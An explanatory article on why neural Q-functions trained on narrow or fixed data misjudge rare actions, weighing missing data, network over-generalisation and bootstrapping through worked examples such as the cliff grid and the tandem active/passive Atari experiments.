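# Over-generalisation in neural value functions trained on narrow data

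## Learning action values from recorded experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Many of its methods train a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will bring, and then take the action with the highest estimate. The network gives estimates even for actions and situations that are rare in its training data, and these estimates can be badly wrong. One proposed explanation is over-generalisation, in which training on the common cases also changes the estimates for the rare ones. The problem is easy to produce. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on Atari video games. The two networks in each pair had the same design but different random starting weights, and they received the same batches of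 data in the same order. Only one of them chose the moves that produced the data. That network learned to play well, but the other generally did not.

### States, actions and coverage

A small example from the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), introduces most of the vocabulary. An agent walks across a grid from a start square in the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right corner. A cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. The agent's current square is the *state*, and the four moves up, down, left and right are the *actions*. Each step brings a *reward* of −1, except a step into the cliff, which brings −100 and returns the agent to the start. On a grid twelve squares wide, the shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps.

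The agent should maximise its total future reward. Most tasks have a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ The cliff task uses γ = 1, so it does not discount rewards. For Atari games, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, set γ to 0.99 and clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. No true value can then exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any estimate above 100 must be wrong.

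A *Q-function* estimates, for each *state-action pair*, the total future reward of taking that action in that state. E is the last square on the cliff edge, one column short of the goal. With the best possible play afterwards, the correct values at E are −2 for right, −4 for up, −4 for left and −113 for down (−100 for the fall and −13 for the walk from the start to the goal).

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest estimated value. At E, that means moving right. An *ε-greedy policy* picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it takes each non-greedy action 2.5% of the time. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that generated the training data. Learning is *off-policy* when the behaviour policy differs from the greedy policy implied by the Q-function.

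Each transition in the data consists of a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stored the most recent million transitions in a *replay buffer* and trained on small random samples from it. Storing transitions allows each one to be used in many updates, and sampling them at random breaks up the strong correlation between successive frames of a game. The buffer also mixes data from many past versions of the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains only on the buffer and collects no new data.

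*Coverage* describes how often each relevant state-action pair appears in the data. Sutton and Barto define it as a strict yes-or-no condition, under which the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action that the policy under evaluation would take. In practice, frequency matters too. If an agent walked the cliff edge perfectly a thousand times, the data would contain a thousand examples of moving right at E and none of moving down.

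### What the estimates train towards

Q-learning, the method behind most of the work on this subject, adjusts the value of a pair each time it meets that pair in the data:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the *target*, and the whole bracket is the *error*. Suppose the agent stands one square to the left of E and steps right. It receives a reward of −1 and arrives at E, where the highest of the four action values is −2, so the target is −3.

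The target contains the learner's own estimate for E. This is *bootstrapping*, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". Early in training the estimate may be poor. In a table that starts with zeros, for example, the first target for this step is −1. Accuracy then spreads backwards from the goal as the values of later squares become correct. Under mild conditions on the step sizes, Q-learning with a lookup table converges to the correct values if every state–action pair keeps receiving updates. However, the maximum is taken over all four entries at E, including any for moves that are missing from the data, so a single wrongly high entry can make the target too high.

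SARSA, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually took next:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

If the agent's next move at E was a random step over the cliff, SARSA's target for the square before E is −1 − 113 = −114. Averaged over an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, and with the correct values above as current estimates, the target is about −5.9, against −3 for Q-learning. Q-learning estimates what the best play would earn, while SARSA estimates what the behaviour policy earns, including its random moves. In Sutton and Barto's run, Q-learning learned the route along the edge, and the agent occasionally fell off because it still made random moves. SARSA learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training. For recorded data, the more important difference is that SARSA only looks up state–action pairs that occur in the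 record.

Monte Carlo learning uses the observed return as its target, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with no estimate of future value. This makes it ordinary regression, because the targets depend only on the data and stay fixed while the estimates change. However, the learner must wait for the episode to end, and like SARSA, it learns the value of the behaviour policy rather than the best policy.

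Bootstrapping and Monte Carlo can learn different values from the same fixed record, even with unlimited training. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B with reward 0, and then ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with reward 1 and one with 0. Both methods give B a value of 3/4. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, which is the only return recorded from A and so has no error on the record. Bootstrapping gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B. If B's future does not depend on how the agent got there, 3/4 is the better prediction for new episodes. Removing bootstrapping can therefore make predictions worse when data is scarce.

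### From a table to shared weights

A table has one entry per state-action pair, and an update changes only one entry. Atari games have far too many screens for a table, so Mnih and colleagues used a neural network, in which each of the weights θ contributes to the estimates for many pairs. Changing the weights to update the estimate for one pair therefore changes the others as well, and a short calculation gives the size of these changes.

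Let $x$ and $y$ be two state-action pairs. The gradient $\nabla Q_\theta(x)$ lists how strongly the prediction at $x$ responds to each weight. A training step at $x$, with error $\delta(x)$ (target minus prediction), moves the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta(x)\,\nabla Q_\theta(x)$$

This is gradient descent on the squared error, with the target treated as a constant. For a small change in the weights, the prediction at $y$ changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that change:

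$$Q_{\theta'}(y) \approx Q_\theta(y) + \alpha\,\delta(x)\,\nabla Q_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla Q_\theta(y)$$

The omitted terms shrink with the square of the step size. A step at $x$ changes the prediction at $y$ by the step size, times the error at $x$, times the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions. That inner product measures the *interference* between $x$ and $y$. The table of these inner products for all pairs of inputs is the *neural tangent kernel*, or *kernel* for short, written $k(x,y)$. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) carries out this expansion for Q-learning. A lookup table is the special case in which each input has its own weight, so $k(x,y)$ is 1 when $x = y$ and 0 otherwise.

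Van Hasselt and colleagues take an example with a single weight $w$ from older work. State 1 has estimated value $w$ and leads to state 2, which has estimated value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is $w = 0$. The gradients are 1 and 2, and the interference between the states is 2. When $w = 1$ and γ = 0.9, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the error is 0.8. Updating state 1 with α = 0.1 raises its value from 1 to 1.08, but also raises the value of state 2 from 2 to 2.16. The target is now 1.944 and the error has grown to 0.864. If training only updates state 1, $w$ grows without limit.

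A *target network* addresses this difficulty. The learner keeps a second copy of the network, computes the targets from it, and refreshes it only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) instead let the copy slowly track the trained network, and found that learning without a target network went very poorly in many of their tasks. A target network delays the feedback but doesn't remove it, and van Hasselt and colleagues still saw divergence in the one-weight example, though it was slower.

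Interference can help or harm. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) separates the effect of an update at $x$ on the prediction at $y$, measured by $k(x,y)$, from its effect on the loss at $y$. For a squared error, the loss measure is $\delta(x)\,\delta(y)\,k(x,y)$. When this is positive, a step at $x$ also reduces the error at $y$. In square E, a network might value moving right at −10 and moving down at −20. Training on right raises its value towards −2. If the interference between the two moves is half as large as that of right with itself, the estimate for down rises by about half as much, to roughly −16, further from the true −113. The same coupling would have helped a network that had learned a useful similarity among squares near the goal.

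Training uses many pairs, not one. If $\rho(x)$ is the share of the data that pair $x$ makes up, the average step changes the prediction at $y$ by

$$\alpha \sum_x \rho(x)\,k(x,y)\,\delta(x)$$

If a state-action pair $y$ is missing from the data, such as stepping down at E, then $\rho(y)$ is zero and $y$ contributes nothing to its own correction. Its value would never change in a table, but in a network it changes with updates to any other pair that the kernel couples to $y$.

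The formula describes one small step, and the kernel shifts as the weights change. In the theoretical limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) used this in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* to derive a closed-form expression for how Q-learning proceeds with changing batches and temporarily frozen targets. Even in this limit, the choice and order of the batches affect the final values. The paper's experiments used a deterministic grid world, so the expression is only a guide to practical networks, which still need to be measured.

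### How an action enters the network

How strongly two actions in the same state interfere depends partly on the design of the network. For Atari, Mnih and colleagues used only four stacked screen frames as input and gave the network a separate output for each of the 4 to 18 actions. This network computes all the action values in one pass, whereas a network that took the action as an input would need one pass per action. Each action has its own weights in the last layer, so different actions interfere only through the shared layers below. If those layers were fixed and only the last one learned, different actions would not interfere at all, although the same action in different states still would.

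A separate output for each action does not work when actions are continuous, such as the torques in a robot's joints. Lillicrap and colleagues note that even three settings for each of seven joints give 2,187 combinations, and that searching for the best continuous action at every step is too slow. They made the action an input to the Q-network and trained a second network, the *actor*, to propose an action for each state. Training adjusts the actor's weights to increase the Q-network's estimate for the proposed action, and the target uses the estimate for that action instead of the maximum over all actions. Because all actions now share the Q-network's last layer, a training step on one recorded torque directly changes the estimates for other torques. The actor can also propose torques that do not appear in the buffer.

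### Where the explanations part

Achiam and colleagues write the average step for all pairs at once:

$$Q' \approx Q + \alpha\,K D\,(T - Q)$$

$K$ is the kernel, $D$ holds the shares of the data, and $T$ is the bootstrapped target. The three are multiplied together, so any of them could cause a large error in the estimate for a rarely recorded action (called an *extrapolation error*, whatever its cause). If the cause is $D$, adding the missing pairs should remove the error. If it is the network, through $K$, the error should appear even when the targets are correct, and further training on the same data may not remove it. If it is $T$, the errors should start modest and grow as the learner reuses its own estimates in its targets, and regression on observed returns should be safe. Most researchers accept that the factors act together, but they disagree about which of them starts the failure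 and which only makes it worse.

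## The view that missing data are the cause

The simplest explanation is that $D$ is the cause, because nobody can work out the value of an action from data that contain no trace of it. In the thousand perfect walks along the cliff edge, the agent always moves right at E. Suppose a second grid differs only in the square below E, which is another goal instead of part of the cliff. Moving down at E is worth −113 on the first grid and −1 on the second, but the same thousand walks produce the same record on both. A learner that has only this record must give the same estimate for both grids, so its estimate is off by at least 56 on one of them. This is true whether the learner is a network, a table or a person, and however long it trains. It can only guess, perhaps by assuming that neighbouring squares have similar values.

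Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and listed absent data first among its causes. They also listed a related cause, which they called model bias. If moves have random outcomes, a few recorded samples can give the wrong odds. For example, if the agent slips into the cliff from some square one time in ten, a batch with three visits to that square will contain no slip about 73% of the time, and the square will look safe.

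### What a lookup table learns from a fixed batch

A lookup table shows the effect of missing data without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when Q-learning repeatedly draws transitions at random from a fixed batch, the table converges to the optimal values of a substitute problem. This problem has the same states and actions as the real one but differs in two ways. First, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, written $p_B(s'|s,a)$, is the fraction of the batch's records of $(s,a)$ that lead to $s'$. Second, if the batch has no record of $(s,a)$, that action leads directly to an extra state where the episode ends, with a reward equal to the initial value of $Q(s,a)$ in the table.

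The proof uses the fact that Q-learning converges to a problem's optimal values if it keeps sampling every state-action pair. Sampling from the batch is the same as sampling from the substitute problem, because each recorded transition comes up with the right frequency. Q-learning never updates an unrecorded pair, so that pair keeps its initial value, which is also its value in the substitute problem.

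The cliff grid shows how far the substitute problem can be from the real one. Suppose the table starts with zeros and the batch holds only the thousand walks. In the substitute problem, every unrecorded move ends the episode with a reward of 0, while every recorded move has a reward of −1. The table converges to −1 for each of the 13 recorded moves and stays at 0 for all others. (The proof assumes a discount factor below 1, but this case is easy to check by hand.) At E the greedy policy goes up, left or down, depending on how it breaks ties, and never right.

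If the same table starts at −200 instead, the unrecorded moves keep that value. The recorded entries converge to their correct values, from −13 at the start to −1 at the last step, and the greedy policy repeats the recorded walk. The entry for moving up at E stays at −200 although its correct value is −4, but this error does no harm because the maximum never selects that entry.

### The size of the error in a table

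For a policy π, Fujimoto and colleagues define tabular extrapolation error as the true value minus the value in the substitute problem, $e(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_B(s,a)$. A negative error means that the estimate is too high. With $p_M$ for the true transition probabilities, the error satisfies

$$e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p_M(s'|s,a) - p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_B(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, e(s',a')$$

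The first sum is the error that arises at the pair itself because the batch gives the wrong probabilities for what happens next. The last term is the error passed back from later pairs.

Suppose a policy walks along the edge, goes up at E and then takes the detour to the goal. With a table of zeros, the estimate for moving up at E is 0 and the true value is −4, so the error is −4. One square to the left of E, the policy moves right. The batch contains that move a thousand times and its transition probabilities are exact, so the first sum is zero. But the whole error from E carries over to this move, which has a true value of −5 and an estimate of −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error carried over would shrink by only 1% per step. So one gap in the data can spoil the estimates of well-recorded moves that lead up to it.

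Fujimoto and colleagues then ask when a table can evaluate a policy without error at the pairs that the policy visits. For this to hold for every reward function, $p_B$ must equal $p_M$ at all of those pairs. This may take infinitely many samples when outcomes are random, but a single record of each pair is enough in a deterministic problem. In a deterministic problem, the error is therefore zero exactly when, in every state the policy visits, it only takes actions that the batch contains for that state. They call such a policy *batch-constrained*. If the batch consists of complete episodes, at least one such policy exists from any recorded starting state.

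This suggests repairing Q-learning by taking the maximum in its target only over actions that the batch contains for the next state. On the cliff grid, starting from a table of zeros, the entry for moving right at E then converges to −2 and the entry for the first step to −13, which are the correct values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems with complete episodes, this version of Q-learning finds the best batch-constrained policy. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The unrecorded entries are as wrong as before, but the learner no longer uses them.

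### How this differs from a network

In a table, more training on the same batch leaves an unrecorded entry at its initial value, so its error neither shrinks nor grows. The designer knows that initial value and can set it low. The recorded entries converge given enough samples and updates, but if the batch has gaps, they are correct only if the maximum never picks a wrong unrecorded entry. In a network, training on the recorded pairs keeps changing the estimates for the unrecorded ones.

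Errors of this kind can occur without a neural network or gradient descent. Fujimoto and colleagues also consider kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates the value of an action in a state by averaging over recorded uses of the same action, with more weight on nearby states. Their example has two states and two actions, and only the second action in the first state earns a reward, which is 1. Suppose the batch contains that action in the first state but not in the second. Because the weights must add up to 1, the estimate for the second state comes entirely from the first, and the method credits the action with a reward that it does not earn there. It is hard to attribute this error to the data alone, since a table would have left the entry at its initial value, but the data do not rule out the method's estimate either.

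### How many episodes a learner may need

An obvious answer to missing data is to collect them with a policy that tries everything. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be extremely expensive, even for a table. In their setting, someone has to choose the behaviour policy in advance, without knowing the environment. The learner then receives the resulting episodes and must find a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of episodes it needs in the worst case is at least of the order of

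$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof uses a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to a dead end. The only reward comes at the end of the chain. It is noisy, and its average is either +2ε or −2ε. The agent should follow the chain if the average is positive and avoid it otherwise. Because the behaviour policy is fixed in advance, Xiao and colleagues can make the action it takes least often in each state the one that leads forward. That action has probability at most $1/A$, so an episode reaches the end with probability at most $1/A^H$. The episodes that fall short look the same whether the average reward is positive or negative.

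With four actions and a chain of ten states, at most about one episode in a million reaches the reward. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the exact expression in the proof gives about 21 million episodes, even though the table has only 44 entries. The exponent is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$ because the chain can include at most every state except the dead end, and a reward after the episode ends doesn't count. If either number is small, the problem is manageable.

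On the same problem, a learner that chose its own actions would fail at most 30 times before reaching the end, because each of the ten states has three wrong actions. It would then need about 70 visits to the noisy reward to tell an average of +0.2 from −0.2 with 95% confidence. Passive data can also be sufficient if a simulator allows any action to be recorded in any state directly. The number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. It grows exponentially when the rare states have to be reached by following a policy.

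Starting with a good behaviour policy does not help. In the chain, a policy that almost never moves forward earns about zero, which is within 2ε of the best possible result. Finding a policy within ε of the best still takes exponentially many episodes.

Xiao and colleagues also gave an upper bound, which nearly matched the lower one, for data from a policy that picks every action uniformly at random, but they later found a mistake in the proof. It treated this policy as equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random for each episode and following it throughout. If an agent has to choose a particular one of two actions ten times in a row in the same state, the random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, while half of all deterministic policies always succeed. In the revised paper, *The Curse of Working with Policy-induced Data in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, the upper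 bound applies to the mixture of deterministic policies, and whether it also holds for the uniform random policy is an open question. The lower bounds still hold, and the new proofs extend them to such mixtures.

These are worst-case results, because the chain is designed to defeat whichever behaviour policy is chosen. They do not show how often ordinary datasets have such gaps. But Xiao and colleagues point out that the promising results in offline reinforcement learning come almost entirely from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, a setup they consider unrealistic.

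### Does sharing weights reduce the need for data?

A learner that shares weights between pairs might be able to fill the gaps. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) studies the simplest kind of sharing, a linear Q-function, in which the value of each pair is the inner product of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ and $d$ unknown weights θ. The paper assumes that the linear form is exactly right and that the pairs in the dataset are the best anyone could choose in advance. For each of these pairs, the learner receives the true reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many samples. Even so, in some problems the learner needs a number of pairs that is exponential in $d$. Xiao and colleagues quote one of the bounds as $(1/(1-\gamma))^{(d-1)/2}$, which is ten billion for γ = 0.99 and 11 features.

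The reason is that a recorded transition gives no direct measurement of a value. If the pair $(s,a)$ earns reward $r$ and leads to the pair $(s^+,a^+)$, the learner only knows that

$$\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s^+,a^+)\big)\cdot\theta = r$$

The learner learns about the difference between the first pair's features and the discounted features of the next pair, which may be tiny. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a single feature that is 0.9 for the first pair and 1 for the next, the difference is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the transition is consistent with any weight. With one feature, the remedy is to query a different pair. In Zanette's problems, the informative pairs lie in a tiny region of feature space whose location depends on the unknown environment. A list of queries chosen in advance will almost certainly miss that region, but an online learner can find it easily.

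Zanette names bootstrapping as the root cause of the difficulty, and contrasts it with extrapolation, since the learner has exact data and no errors to extrapolate. Zanette uses "bootstrapping" more broadly than the rest of this literature, to mean that the value of one state depends on the value of the next, whatever the learner does. The bound therefore covers algorithms that never train on their own estimates, and it supports the view that missing information is the cause. However, if episodes have a fixed length $H$, about $dH$ well-chosen queries are enough, and in a table one exact query per state-action pair is enough.

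### Rare pairs and good starting points

Missing data can't explain errors on pairs that the data do contain. Suppose someone adds one episode with a fall at E to the thousand walks. In a deterministic grid, that one record fully describes the result of moving down at E. With the maximum restricted to recorded actions, a table's entry for that move will converge to −113, however rarely the fall is sampled in training. When a network is trained on the same batch, the fall comes up about once in 13,000 draws, and each of the other draws can shift the network's estimate. If the network still gets the value badly wrong, it has failed to use information that was in the data.

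Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge this by including "training mismatch" in their list of causes, which can occur even when there is enough data. Training samples transitions uniformly from the batch, so the loss weights each state-action pair in proportion to how common it is. In a table, this only affects how quickly an entry converges, because each entry can reach its own minimum regardless of the others. A network that can't fit every pair at once fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

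The other difficulty is explaining why a network that starts well can get worse. If a table starts with the correct value in every entry, training it on a batch from a deterministic problem changes nothing, however narrow the batch. The unrecorded entries keep their initial values, and the targets for the recorded entries are already correct. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney ran a comparable test with networks. They copied a trained Atari network, froze the original, and continued to train the copy on data the original generated. In many games the copy's play became much worse, although it had started with a good policy.

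A defender of the missing-data view can reply that the copy's mistakes would not have lasted if the data had covered them. Fujimoto and colleagues, who saw estimates diverge in a simulated hopping robot, describe how a learner that collects its own data corrects such mistakes. If it overestimates an action, its policy tries that action, and the disappointing result lowers the estimate. A learner with a fixed dataset never gets that result. This explains well why the errors persist, but not why the copy's estimates moved away from a good starting point.

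## The view that the network generalises too far

If a copied network gets worse while it trains only on recorded actions, the training must also be changing its estimates for other actions. Ostrovski and colleagues think this routinely happens when neural networks train on narrow data. Such data contain too few examples of rare actions to correct these changes, so a poor action may eventually get the highest estimate.

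### A worked example

Suppose a robot can push with moderate or strong force, but its data contains only moderate pushes. Its Q-function describes each action by two numbers, called *features*, and estimates the action's value as a weighted sum of them. The moderate push has the features (1, 0) and the strong push has (1.2, 0.5). The first feature might measure force and the second the strain on the motor, which only the strong push causes. The true value of the moderate push is 10. The strong push stalls the motor, so its true value is 0.

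Both weights start at zero, and training uses only the moderate push, with a target of 10. The second feature of that push is 0, so the updates change only the first weight. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates change as follows.

| Updates | First weight | Estimate for moderate push | Estimate for strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 7.82 |
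| 50 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 11.94 |
| limit | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.2, while the inner product of the moderate push's gradient with itself is 1. Each update therefore moves the estimate for the strong push 1.2 times as far as the estimate for the moderate push, which it is meant to correct. The greedy policy ends up choosing the strong push, which is worth nothing. By then the training error is zero, so the loss gradient is also zero and further training on the same data cannot correct the mistake.

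A lookup table would leave the strong push at its initial value of 0, which happens to be correct. In the linear function, training brings the first weight to 10 whatever its initial value, and this contributes 12 to the estimate for the strong push. The second weight keeps its initial value, so it can also add error, as an initial value in a table can.

Whether the error does any harm depends on the features. If the strong push had the features (0.8, 0.5), its estimate would end at 8. That would still be wrong, but the greedy policy would keep choosing the moderate push.

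A few examples of the strong push correct its estimate only slightly. Suppose the robot tries the strong push once after the estimates have settled at 10 for the moderate push and 12 for the strong one. One update towards the true value of 0 lowers the strong push's estimate from 12 to 9.97, but it also lowers the moderate push's estimate from 10 to 8.56. The next hundred or so updates on the moderate push restore its estimate to 10 and raise the strong push's estimate to 11.7, which undoes about 85% of the correction. At this rate the robot must try the strong push eight times before the greedy policy returns to the moderate one, whereas a table starting from the same estimates would need two tries.

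The correction eventually succeeds, because the weights (10, −24) give both actions their true values. A function without the second feature cannot fit both values. If the strong push makes up 1% of its data, the best fit gives 9.86 for the moderate push and 11.83 for the strong push, and more data in the same proportions would not change this.

### Data, network and bootstrapping

Ostrovski and colleagues name three factors behind the failure of their passive networks. The first is the data distribution, since the passive network may misjudge actions that the active network rarely takes. The second is function approximation, the use of a network in place of a table. A non-linear network may extrapolate wrongly to state-action pairs that are rare in the data. They write that this tendency "can be inherent and persistent", meaning that it does not depend on the initial weights and that more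 training on the same distribution does not reduce it. The third is bootstrapping, which can enlarge an initially small error.

On this view, the data and the network together cause the problem. The data contain too few examples of rare actions to constrain the network's value estimates for them, and the network extrapolates poorly.

Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states, as it does with a tabular value function. If an earlier state leads to the one with the two pushes, with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier state's target is 11.88 instead of the correct 9.9. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it, mainly because passive networks still failed when they trained on the active network's targets or on observed returns.

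Achiam and colleagues had already tied instability to the network's generalisation in 2019, with a formal condition for linear Q-functions. Number the state-action pairs, and let $K_{ij}$ be the kernel entry for pairs $i$ and $j$ and $\rho_i$ the share of the data that pair $i$ makes up. If the step size is small enough, every average Q-learning update is certain to bring the estimates closer to the correct values when, for every pair $i$,

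$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}|}{\rho_i\,K_{ii}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The top of the left-hand fraction measures how strongly updates on all the other pairs move pair $i$, and the bottom measures how strongly its own updates move it. With γ = 0.99, the fraction must be at most 1/199. If the strong push makes up 1% of the robot's data, updates on the moderate push move it about 70 times as strongly as its own updates do, which is about 14,000 times the limit.

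Failing this test doesn't prove that learning will fail. The robot's estimates eventually become correct when the targets are fixed and the data contain both pushes. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and it may not explain why linear methods often work in practice. They draw a general rule from it: learning is less likely to be stable when the kernel has large entries between different pairs. They also describe how generalisation and missing data can make each other worse. A network that generalises little leaves the values of missing pairs near their starting points, so its estimates are inaccurate but don't necessarily run away. A network that generalises widely may raise all of those values. Bootstrapping would then raise the targets for the recorded pairs, and training on those targets would raise the values of the missing pairs again.

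### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski and colleagues took the idea for their test from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein linked pairs of young animals so that both saw the same moving scene but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control learned to see adequately.

Each pair has an *active* and a *passive* network. The active network plays, and both networks train on a replay buffer of its latest million transitions. The passive network plays only in tests, and those games never enter the buffer. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had used a similar design in 2019.

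Both networks learn by Double-DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning with the target

$$r + \gamma\,\bar Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the network in training and $\bar Q$ is its target network. One network picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, which reduces the upward bias of taking a maximum over noisy estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues ran three pairs of networks on each of 57 Atari games. Each pair trained for 200 iterations of one million steps, and both networks in the pair played 500,000 test steps after every iteration. Most of the follow-up tests used two easy games, Breakout and Pong, and two harder ones, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

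The passive networks generally did much worse than the active ones. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same effect in four small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and in five games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It also appeared in three Atari games with R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network and hundreds of parallel players collecting data. Pong was an exception in several of the tests. It has only three actions, and in many of its states the choice of action has no lasting consequence, so a policy can play well with poor value estimates.

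The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active network preferred, but agreed less on the values of other actions. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average across the 57 games. Two players choosing at random would differ 75% of the time with four actions and 94% of the time with 18. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly over-estimated some of the values, and the over-estimation grew during training.

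A passive network can also fail without such large errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the same rewards by one step lowers an action's value by about 1%, so a 2% error on a rare action can be enough to change the greedy choice. Each wrong choice may lead to states that the active network seldom visited, where the passive network's estimates are even less reliable. A policy with a 1% chance of leaving the familiar path at each step has about a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps, and an Atari game can last for thousands of steps.

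### Changing the network

If the network is part of the cause, changing it should change the gap between the active and passive scores. In the most direct test, Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive Atari network share the first $k$ of its five layers of weights with the active network. Only the active network trained the shared layers, and the passive network trained the rest of its own. The more layers they shared, the better the passive network played. When it trained only its last layer, it matched the active network.

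One reason to expect this is that different actions do not interfere when only the last layer learns. Training on the robot's moderate push therefore cannot raise the estimated value of the strong push in the way it did before.

But the passive layer may have matched the active one for a reason that doesn't depend on how widely either generalised. Two linear layers that receive the same inputs and targets become more alike as they train, because each small gradient step either shrinks the difference between their weights or leaves it unchanged.

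This objection is weaker against the forked version of the test, in which the passive network starts as a copy of the frozen active one and so does not need to converge to it. Ostrovski and colleagues froze the first $k$ layers of the copy and trained the rest on the frozen network's data. The copy's play collapsed about equally badly whether they froze none, one, two or three layers, and much less badly only when they froze four, which left one layer trainable. They call the results with shared layers a strong but indirect hint that the network is responsible.

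Another test checked whether a passive network can represent a good policy at all. The network learned to reproduce the active network's outputs for every action in each recorded state, including actions not taken, instead of learning from rewards. This closed most of the gap between the two networks, and all of it in some games. The architecture is therefore adequate for those games when every action has a target. A gap remained in the other games even with these targets.

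The evidence on network size is less clear. Ostrovski and colleagues tested it on the four small control tasks, because Atari networks need extensive retuning when their architecture changes. They gave both networks zero, one or two hidden layers of 4, 128 or 512 units. In the main text, they report that the performance gap shrank as the networks became wider and grew as they became deeper. In the appendix, they describe the opposite, that the passive network's relative performance improved with depth and declined with width. This is probably a slip, because they also present the appendix results as mostly matching the main text. Their own summary of the paper repeats the main text's version.

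Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the effect of width to capacity. A larger network is less constrained to give rare actions the same values as common ones, much as the robot's function needs its second feature to fit both pushes. They speculate that deeper networks tend towards simpler solutions and so may generalise more widely.

The scoring of these runs also calls for caution. Changing the architecture changes the active network's play too, so they subtract the lowest score that either network reached in the run from both scores, then report the passive score as a fraction of the active one. If the active network is at that minimum, they set the fraction to 1. A pair of networks too small to learn anything would therefore appear to have no gap.

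Ostrovski and colleagues changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, from RMSProp to Adam. The active and passive networks both played better, but the relative gap between them hardly changed. Changing the learning algorithm had a larger effect. They kept a Double-DQN agent as the active player and trained the passive network with QR-DQN, which predicts a spread of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The passive network then matched the active one in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but did worse than an ordinary passive network in Pong and Seaquest.

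### How much a single update changes

Over-generalisation requires training on a few examples to have large effects elsewhere. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how many greedy actions change after one update. In a typical Atari run, a single update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. The average was about 9% for Double-DQN and 6% for R2D2. They had informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

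They then tested several explanations with the forked design, on five games. The rapid changes continued when a frozen policy generated the data, and also when the targets were fixed returns. The changes fell sharply only when training was limited to the last layer, the same condition in which the forked copies of Ostrovski and colleagues largely kept their skill, and the only one in which they did. In Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, using a function approximator was by far the strongest correlate of the changes. Schaul and colleagues propose that the changes require both a noisy training process and a network in which any update can affect every state, and offer this as a partial explanation of the tandem results.

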